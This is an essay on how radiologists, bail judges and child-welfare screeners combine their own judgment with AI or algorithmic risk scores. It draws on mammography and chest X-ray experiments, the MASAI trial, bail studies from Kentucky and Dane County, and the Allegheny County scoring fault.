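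One possible cause is reduced search effort, which Taib and colleagues infer from eye-tracking. Readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second when reading these 14 cases with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong.

A drop of about 6% is small compared with the loss of nearly half the detections. It was also measured over the whole case, so it doesn't show that readers looked less at the tumour itself. They may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. In another eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer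 more accurately overall. This shift of attention would help them find tumours in marked areas but make them more likely to miss tumours elsewhere.

Together, the two experiments make it likely that suggestions change what people examine as well as how they judge it. A radiologist who barely searches the unmarked tissue misses the evidence that would reveal the software's errors. Telling radiologists to be more sceptical of the AI's marks would not solve this. Reading the images before the marks appear might help, because radiologists would then search all the tissue, but it would take up some of the time the software is supposed to save.

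The results for healthy women were the opposite. On the 14 cases with false marks, median specificity (the share of healthy women a reader correctly clears) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so the advice-caused error was −18 points. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. Only two did when the AI showed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. A low score may have reassured the readers.

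Readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone once they had AI support, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish experiment, found both changes across its whole set of images, with sensitivity falling by 7%, specificity rising by 28% and reading time falling by 38%. If general reluctance also affected Taib and colleagues' readers, the software's failure to mark those 14 tumours doesn't explain all of the 32 points. The finding that eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong is weak evidence against this explanation, because it comes from an experiment with ten readers.

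### The MASAI trial

The best evidence about real screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. With AI, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

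*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, brings together the trial's three reports. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Finding more cancers would be of little benefit if the AI caused radiologists to miss other, more dangerous ones. The trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), therefore counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

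ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the interval includes no reduction at all. The trial's aim was to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% satisfies that. This is good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers, and weak evidence of a decrease.

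Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The counts published by ecancer show where the rise in sensitivity came from:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, so many of the extra detections were probably tumours that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding some of these early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm, and treating them would be overtreatment. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

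MASAI also tested more than suggestion-only AI. A radiologist decided whether to recall each woman, but the software's risk score determined whether a second radiologist read the images. The trial shows that the whole arrangement worked at least as well as two radiologists without AI, but it can't show how much the software's marks contributed or how well radiologists caught its mistakes.

### Better results overall, with new misses

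The trial and the experiments are compatible because MASAI counts all the cancers found under each arrangement, while Taib and colleagues isolate the cases the AI got wrong.

An invented example, with totals close to the trial's sensitivity figures, shows how both results can be true. Suppose 1,000 women at screening have cancer, and the AI marks 850 of the tumours and misses 150. Without AI, radiologists find 680 of the 850 and 60 of the 150, for a total of 740. With AI, they find 770 of the 850 but only 30 of the 150, for a total of 800. The programme finds 60 more cancers, but radiologists now miss 80% of the tumours the AI misses (the pass-through rate), up from 60% without AI, so advice-caused error is 20 points. At least 30 women get a normal result even though radiologists would have found their cancer without AI.

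The experiments also contained far more AI errors than a screening programme would. The AI was wrong on 30% of the later images in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and on nearly half of those in Taib and colleagues'. In MASAI's AI group, about eight women in 1,000 had a cancer that screening found or that appeared afterwards. If the software missed a fifth of these, that would be fewer than two women in 1,000, so the programme could still do better with AI than without it even if radiologists often repeated the software's errors.

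Radiologists can also give AI too little weight, which loses some of the possible benefit. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that in another trial, radiologists recalled only 4.6% of the women whom the AI alone had flagged, although 22% of those recalled had cancer.

Rare errors may be harder to catch. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might miss a decline in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of local cases. But responsibility for real patients could make radiologists more careful.

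In MASAI, a cancer to which the software gives a low score is read by one radiologist instead of two, so the cases where the AI is most wrong get fewer human checks. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version of the software used in MASAI on Norwegian screening data. The software gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Under MASAI's rule, the other 12.9% would have gone to a single reader. So would most interval cancers, since only 45.0% of them got the top score.

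England announced a larger trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Comparing cancer rates alone can't identify the women whose cancers radiologists missed because of the AI, however large the trial. To find such cases among the 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group, researchers could start by having radiologists read the original mammograms without the software, mixed with enough normal ones that the radiologists don't expect a cancer in each.

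## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI probabilities

In the mammography experiments, the software proposed a rating or marked an area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. Other systems give a probability, such as a 30% chance that a patient has pneumonia. A probability shows the AI's uncertainty, which should make its errors easier to catch, but the radiologist has to work out how much it should change their own estimate. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists do this.

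### The experiment

The participants were 227 professional radiologists, most of them from companies that read images remotely for US healthcare providers. They read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 Stanford model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and it used only the image.

Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's history, and with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, the radiologist gave a probability and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's past performance and saw 50 examples of its output.

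Most participants saw each case only once, but 68 read the same X-rays with and without AI. Of these, 33 waited at least two weeks before seeing a case again, and 35 read every case first without AI and then with it.

Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, set the correct answers. They read every case with the patient's history, and a finding counted as present if the probabilities they gave averaged above 50%. Agarwal and colleagues used experts because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the existing tests mainly for patients they already suspect have the condition. Accuracy therefore means agreement with the specialists, who could all make the same mistake. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

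### Gains and losses behind a flat average

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its probabilities did not make them more accurate on average. With only the X-ray, their estimates were 22.6 percentage points from the specialists' verdict, which was counted as 0% or 100%. Adding the AI's probabilities increased this distance by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Adding the patient's history reduced it by 0.9 points, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

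The radiologists moved their estimates closer to the AI's, and the average gap shrank from 21.2 points to 17.2. They did better when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. The AI rarely gave probabilities above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about those cases. Seeing the AI's probability helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

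In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined 140 of these radiologists on 15 findings. Inaccurate AI probabilities made readers less accurate overall and on half of the individual findings, so the advice caused errors. Years of experience, specializing in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who benefited from the AI. This doesn't conflict with the mammography result, where experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions, because Yu and colleagues tested the overall benefit of AI.

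### How an ideal reader would combine two estimates

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a Bayesian reader, who follows the rules of probability and knows how reliable each source of information is. More information can't make such a reader's decisions worse on average, because the reader gives useless information no weight. The radiologists' decisions did get worse on uncertain cases when they saw the AI's probabilities, so they weren't reasoning as a Bayesian reader would.

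The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 30% is odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The Bayesian reader starts with their own odds and multiplies:

combined odds = own odds × likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the AI gives this estimate to patients who have the finding as to patients who don't. A ratio above 1 raises the reader's estimate, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

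If the AI used separate evidence, such as a blood test that the reader had not seen, its ratio could be the same whatever the reader thought of the X-ray. For an AI with accurate probabilities, the ratio would then equal the AI's odds divided by the odds for an average patient. When the AI and the reader look at the same image, the comparison has to be among patients who gave the reader the same impression:

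likelihood ratio = P(AI's estimate | finding present, reader's impression) / P(AI's estimate | finding absent, reader's impression)

A shadow that worries the radiologist often raises the AI's estimate too, even if it is harmless. The AI's agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems, and the correct likelihood ratio is closer to 1.

Suppose that 15% of patients have a finding, about the rate in the experiment. A reader puts one patient at 30% because of a faint shadow, and the AI gives 30% because of the same shadow. If the AI has picked up nothing that the reader missed, the correct ratio is 1 and the combined estimate stays at 30%. A reader who treats the AI as independent evidence counts the shadow twice. This reader divides the AI's odds of 0.43 by the average patient's odds of 0.18, which gives a ratio of 2.43, and then multiplies their own odds of 0.43 by that ratio. The combined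 odds are 1.04, a probability of 51%.

### Too little weight and double-counting

To describe what the radiologists did, Agarwal and colleagues put a weight on each source:

log combined odds = b × log likelihood ratio + d × log own odds

A Bayesian reader has b = d = 1 and uses the ratio that accounts for the shared image. The version that best fit the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and used the ratio that ignores the overlap. The radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight a Bayesian would, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own.

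Giving the AI too little weight would do no harm by itself. A reader who underweights the correct ratio still moves part of the way in the right direction, so a Bayesian would also have made any change in decision that results. Double-counting, however, can cause errors at any positive weight. The table applies double-counting to the patient with the faint shadow, keeping the reader's own estimate at full weight.

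| How the reader uses the AI's 30% | Own odds multiplied by | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for the shared image | 1 | 30% |
| Treats it as independent, with a weight of 0.26 | 1.26 | 35% |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 2.43 | 51% |

The typical radiologist in the experiment acted as if a false alarm was half as bad as a missed finding, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the probability is above one in three. The reader in the second row therefore recommends a follow-up that the evidence doesn't justify, despite giving the AI only a quarter of full weight. If this reader trusted the AI more, the estimate would move further from 30%.

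Double-counting can also move people in the wrong direction. Suppose the reader had put this patient at 60% and the AI still gave 30%. A Bayesian might go below 60% because the AI's figure is lower. A reader who treats that figure as independent evidence goes up to 65%, because 30% is twice the average patient's risk. Similarly, the radiologists' estimates rose on average when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, whereas the Bayesian benchmark predicts a fall.

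Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by the error that double-counting should cause at full weight, then measured how seeing the AI's probabilities affected each group.

| Expected effect of double-counting | Share of readings | Change in distance from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
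| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares of the readings, these changes add up to a loss of about 0.2 points. The average barely changes because a large gain on a quarter of the readings is offset by smaller losses on the rest.

The evidence for double-counting is stronger than the evidence that radiologists favoured their own estimates over the AI's. After Agarwal and colleagues corrected for how well the radiologists' stated probabilities matched the specialists' verdicts, the weights were almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI's estimates and 0.64 for the radiologists' own. The model with double-counting still fitted better than the alternatives.

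The weighted formula may poorly describe how people change their minds. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 members of the public judge from photographs whether people were over 21, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Participants revised their estimates most when the AI contradicted a firm belief, whereas the formula predicts relatively small changes in those cases. Two other rules fitted the results better. Radiologists may behave differently, because these participants were not experts and the AI gave them a verdict without a probability. Agarwal and colleagues measured the harm on uncertain cases directly, so that finding doesn't depend on the formula.

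### Assigning each case to a radiologist or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. Even where the AI's low probabilities improved radiologists' estimates, the AI alone did better than radiologists did with its help.

One study used the AI's probability of airspace opacity to work out whether each case should go to the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees that probability. It assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per case. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's probability. If radiologists updated their judgments as Bayesians, the best assignment would show it to them much more often.

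This scheme largely removes screening, because nobody checks the cases that the AI decides. But the AI's errors can't mislead a radiologist who never sees its output. Many of the AI's cases would be normal X-rays. Research such as *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification* covers software that sorts normal from abnormal images without a radiologist. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show anything abnormal.

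The case for letting the AI decide depends partly on who sets the correct answers. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five specialists' verdict with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% or 48% of radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the patient's history. The specialists are probably the better standard, but a hospital would want stronger evidence before removing human review. Uncertain AI probabilities caused harm under both standards.

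The calculation also treats one finding at a time. If the AI can rule out an opacity but a radiologist still has to look for a broken rib, the hospital saves little of their time. The calculation also uses readings from the experiment, where nobody had assigned cases this way. Radiologists who know that the AI sends them only difficult cases can infer something about its estimate without seeing it, and may read the X-rays differently. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

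Another objection is that hospitals could try to correct the mistakes first. In an interview for Krass's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring suggests training people to combine probabilities, or training AI on information that radiologists aren't already using. The second approach would reduce the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologists', so treating the AI as independent would be less of a mistake. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring adds that such an AI might help people more even if it was slightly less accurate alone.

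A later experiment with online fact-checkers supports only part of the conclusion. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases along with the AI's prediction. But showing the prediction added almost nothing, so most of the benefit again came from dividing the cases between the AI and people.

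Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the paper on the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since proposed several ways to separate the roles of radiologists and AI. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, one is dividing cases between the two. Rajpurkar and Topol also want hospitals to run pilots that measure accuracy and patient outcomes.

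### Later evidence

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists on 15 findings, counting any probability above 50% as a positive diagnosis. Accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more from the AI. This makes some sense because people who misjudge their own reliability can't weigh it correctly against the AI's. However, the association was not statistically significant with another common measure of calibration.

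Some experiments have found clear benefits. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, all six groups of readers, from junior radiographers to a board-certified radiologist, detected collapsed lungs better with AI. The lack of average improvement in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues may therefore not apply to other X-ray findings, readers or systems.

The best evidence from everyday practice concerns lung clots on CT scans. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists as a US health system introduced AI that flagged suspected clots. Radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or begun to defer to the AI. Patient death rates stayed roughly the same. But the study compares radiologists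 with the AI, not with an independent diagnosis, so it can't show how many wrong flags they accepted.

Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice. On 54% of those later scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been mistakes, although treatment could also have dissolved real clots.

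## Judges setting bail with a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home until trial, and under what conditions. One common condition is cash bail, money the person must deposit with the court to leave jail. Many courts give the judge a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. Researchers call either event pretrial misconduct.

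These scores are much simpler than software that reads X-rays. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, adds up points for factors such as age, the current charge and criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes/no flag for the risk of violent crime. Separate rules turn these results into a recommendation. Albright (2025) stresses in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that these rules are a policy choice, because the same predictions can support many different recommendations.

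Judges get the recommendation quickly and don't have to follow it. In Kentucky, which Albright studied, a court officer phones the judge and describes the case, and the judge decides within a few minutes. To reject the recommendation, the judge only has to give a reason, such as "flight risk". In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges get a written report with the scores, the recommendation and details the algorithm doesn't use, such as whether the person is homeless. Judges there generally decide before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes.

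### Errors that nobody observes

When a judge wrongly jails someone who would have behaved well if released, nothing reveals the mistake. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. A cancer that a radiologist misses, by contrast, usually shows up later.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Does anyone see how the person behaves when released? |
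|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Yes |
| Release | Detain | No |
| Detain | Release | Yes |
| Detain | Detain | No |

A pass-through rate requires a count of all the wrong recommendations, which nobody can make here. Looking only at released people doesn't solve the problem, because judges may jail people who seem risky for reasons missing from the records. Released people would then be safer than jailed people with the same score, so their behaviour would understate the misconduct that would follow if the algorithm released both groups.

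### Judges compared with the algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges went against the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Still, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, which shows that the judges did not ignore it.

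A judge might override the algorithm because they want to release more people, or because they disagree about who is risky. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, comparing a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. If the judge ranks people as the algorithm does, misconduct among those released will be the same under both, so any difference reflects whom the judge chose to release.

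The comparison requires outcomes for people whom the rule would release but the judge jailed. To estimate these, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so all judges see similar defendants. If one judge released everyone below a certain score, that judge's cases would show the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the kind of people other judges had jailed. Where no judge was that lenient, they plotted misconduct against release rates for all the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

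An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, although this figure has a standard error of 14 points. A more sophisticated algorithm using the same information would have outperformed 95% of the judges.

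The misconduct rate was 15.9% among defendants whom judges released. Angelova and colleagues conclude that releasing all defendants would lower the rate, to an estimated 14.7%. The number of incidents, however, would rise from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants, because more people would be free to commit them.

Most defendants commit no misconduct, so even random decisions to release people against a recommendation to detain would mostly seem correct. The published averages imply that about 29% of the people judges released this way later committed misconduct, so roughly seven in ten of these overrides seem correct. How often a judge overrode the algorithm was also not significantly related to how well the judge did. A court therefore can't use the number of overrides as evidence that its judges are catching errors.

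### What marked the better judges

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. A judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, so luck is unlikely to explain all the differences. But the estimates for individual judges are noisy, so to study what the better judges had in common, Angelova and colleagues had to define "high-skill" loosely. They included any judge whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

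The high-skill judges resembled the others in experience, political affiliation and how they used the information in the score, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill. The main difference seems to be how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race. Court records show that the other judges were harsher on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well.

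The other judges also reacted more to dramatic news. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after a hearing in which an unrelated defendant faced a serious violent charge while on pretrial release. The high-skill judges' rates barely changed. A judge may therefore override the score because it missed something about the defendant or because of a recent, unrelated event.

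The study does not show whether the score helped or harmed the judges, because every judge saw it. Measuring errors caused by the score would require a comparison with similar cases that judges decided without it.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, gave officials the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation in a random half of first hearings. The official chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which means release without payment. Kosuke Imai and colleagues published a first analysis of the interim data in 2023. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2025) used a slightly updated version of the data with 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

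The figures below come from counts in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | Official did not see the recommendation | Official saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail when the algorithm recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the algorithm recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Decisions that differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

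Officials who had not seen the recommendation decided differently from it in 30.1% of cases. Seeing it reduced the disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, to 24.5%. Most of the remaining disagreements were therefore probably decisions that officials would have made anyway, and only some can reflect a considered rejection of the advice. In a court where everyone sees the score, both kinds would appear in the records as overrides.

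Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the accuracy of decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: a signature bond followed by a new crime, and cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. Selective labels hide the second kind, but random assignment makes it possible to measure how its rate changes when officials see the score. The share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond should be about the same whether or not officials see the score. Some of these people get a signature bond, and the records show that they committed no crime. The rest get unnecessary cash bail. If the first number is lower by 10 per 1,000 cases when officials see the score, the second must be higher by about 10.

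Some decisions moved towards the algorithm, but the overall error rate stayed about the same. Taken at face value, this means the advice turned about as many right decisions into wrong ones as it corrected. The estimate has a margin of error, so the advice may have had a small net benefit or harm.

The algorithm alone did worse than the officials. The trial had no cases in which the algorithm decided, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have had. Across that range, the algorithm would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail. Llama 3, an open language model, was also harsher than the officials when given the same information, although it is far weaker than today's models.

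Whether the officials' decisions were better overall depends on how bad each type of error is. The evidence clearly favours the officials' decisions if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. The comparison is inconclusive at lower ratios, and it does not favour the algorithm at any ratio tested.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report, which reached a similar conclusion about the score's effect. Among people with the second-highest score for new crimes, 45% got a signature bond when officials saw the assessment, compared with 58% when they didn't. But the assessment had no significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Danser and colleagues think the most likely reasons are that the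 assessment predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred few people.

Before these results were available, the county decided to provide the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

### Why the studies disagree about the algorithm

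In the mid-Atlantic city the algorithm did better than most judges, while in Dane County it did worse than the officials. The places and scores differ, and the assessment's poor predictions in Dane County may explain part of the gap. The two studies also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm so that it released as many people as each judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Dane County assessment's recommendations without adjusting them. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while officials imposed it in 25%.

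That extra harshness would count against even a fairly good score. New crimes occurred in only about a quarter of the Dane County cases, so most additional cash bail would probably fall on people who would have behaved well. An algorithm can rank people by risk better than a judge does and still make worse recommendations if its threshold is badly set. A judge who corrects for a bad threshold fixes a real error, even if they rank defendants no better than the algorithm does.

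### Recommendations as cover from blame

Albright used a change in Kentucky law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information it carries. Judges could already learn whether the state's algorithm rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation against cash bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how the algorithm calculated risk. If judges used recommendations only as information about risk, their decisions should have stayed the same.

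Judges became more lenient where the recommendation applied. Before the law, they set no cash bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards, that rate rose by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The data cover about 131,000 cases. Albright measured the bail decision itself, which the records always show, so selective labels are not a problem. But because the study didn't measure outcomes, it can't show whether the decisions became more accurate.

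The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously been free to disregard. This change could have affected the result, but Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk threshold. Leniency also rose by about 15 points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a score.

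Albright's explanation is that recommendations protect judges from blame. If a released person commits a crime, the public may blame the judge. If a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody can tell, so the judge faces little criticism. Selective labels therefore affect judges' incentives as well as researchers' measurements. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature that wrote it. Departing from a recommendation can increase the blame. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail killed someone, a chief prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

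Kentucky's results show that information about risk can't explain the whole effect, but they don't prove that blame explains the rest. Judges may have treated the recommendation as an instruction from the legislature, or followed it because rejecting it required a reason. Judges' behavior around elections gives the blame theory some support. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

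A judge who doubts a recommendation and has good evidence against it may still follow it for fear of blame, because a mistake would be easier to defend if the algorithm had recommended it. This motive is separate from trust or haste, and more training in spotting the algorithm's errors would not remove it.

Changing judges' decisions also does not necessarily reduce incarceration. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms built around risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration rates. It also found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

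### Aims that the score leaves out

These studies mostly treat a good decision as one that correctly predicts misconduct, but a judge may have other aims. Someone held in jail can lose their job or leave children without a carer, and a missed court date does less harm than a violent crime. A judge who accepts a slightly higher risk of a missed court date to keep a parent at home may be making a reasonable choice that the study counts as poor prediction.

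Angelova and colleagues have a partial answer. By law, judges in the city they studied could consider only the risk of misconduct, so they could not justify worse results by citing other aims. When the researchers repeated the comparison with each offence weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges also generally treated white and non-white defendants with the same risk more equally, so concern for racial fairness is unlikely to explain the other judges' results.

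The answer also applies only where the law sets a single aim. Angelova and colleagues accept that their method would not suit sentencing, where judges may weigh several aims. Discretion can work better in other public services, as it did when child-welfare workers overrode wrong scores.

Another difficulty is that the score predicts how people will behave if released, not whom cash bail would deter. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen with cash bail as well as without it. But their measure counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would pay the bail and commit the same crime. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people in Dane County would behave differently because of the bail decision. A judge who could recognise those people would have a good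 reason to depart from the score.

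## People who overrode wrong suggestions: a child-welfare hotline, court filings and quiz teams

Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they were free to override, but people in some other settings have overridden wrong suggestions. The best-documented case is a child-welfare hotline where the software showed some wrong scores for more than two years.

### The scoring fault in Allegheny County

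Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect. A screener takes the call and decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has also given a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records such as past child-welfare cases and criminal history. The score predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. If the placement score is 18 or higher, the tool marks the case for "mandatory" investigation, but a screener can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

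The tool fetched its inputs from county databases in real time, and some queries wrongly returned zero. A parent with several earlier child-welfare cases could therefore appear to have none. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, and the wrong ones were usually too low. The fault lasted until February 2019, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). Screeners didn't know about it, but they had spoken to the caller before the score appeared, and they could look up the correct records themselves.

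De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Among cases with the same displayed score, in the range from 11 to 15, screeners investigated at different rates depending on whether that score was correct. If they had followed the tool blindly, the rates would have been the same.

| Displayed score of 11–15 was | Share investigated | Share of investigations that led to services for the family |
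|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Screeners investigated the cases with scores that were too low about twice as often, and the last column suggests they were right to. They weren't simply ignoring the tool, either. After it arrived, the share investigated among cases whose correct score called for mandatory investigation rose from 58% to 71%. That share was about the same whether the displayed score was correct or far too low.

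This is good evidence that screeners used other information, but it doesn't show that the wrong scores had no influence. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found in a longer version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the fault did not affect cases at random. Cases scored too low seem to have been riskier than correctly scored cases with the same true score, so screeners might have investigated even more of them if they had seen the right number. Large errors were also uncommon. Only 10% of the cases that should have had a mandatory flag were off by more than five points, so most still had fairly high scores.

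Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of cases wrongly given a mandatory flag, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, so they were only somewhat more sceptical of the false flags. Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners investigated falsely flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and that these investigations less often led to services. This hints at automation bias, but there were only 41 such cases. The flag also limited what screeners could decide alone. They needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case, but could investigate a low-scoring family without it.

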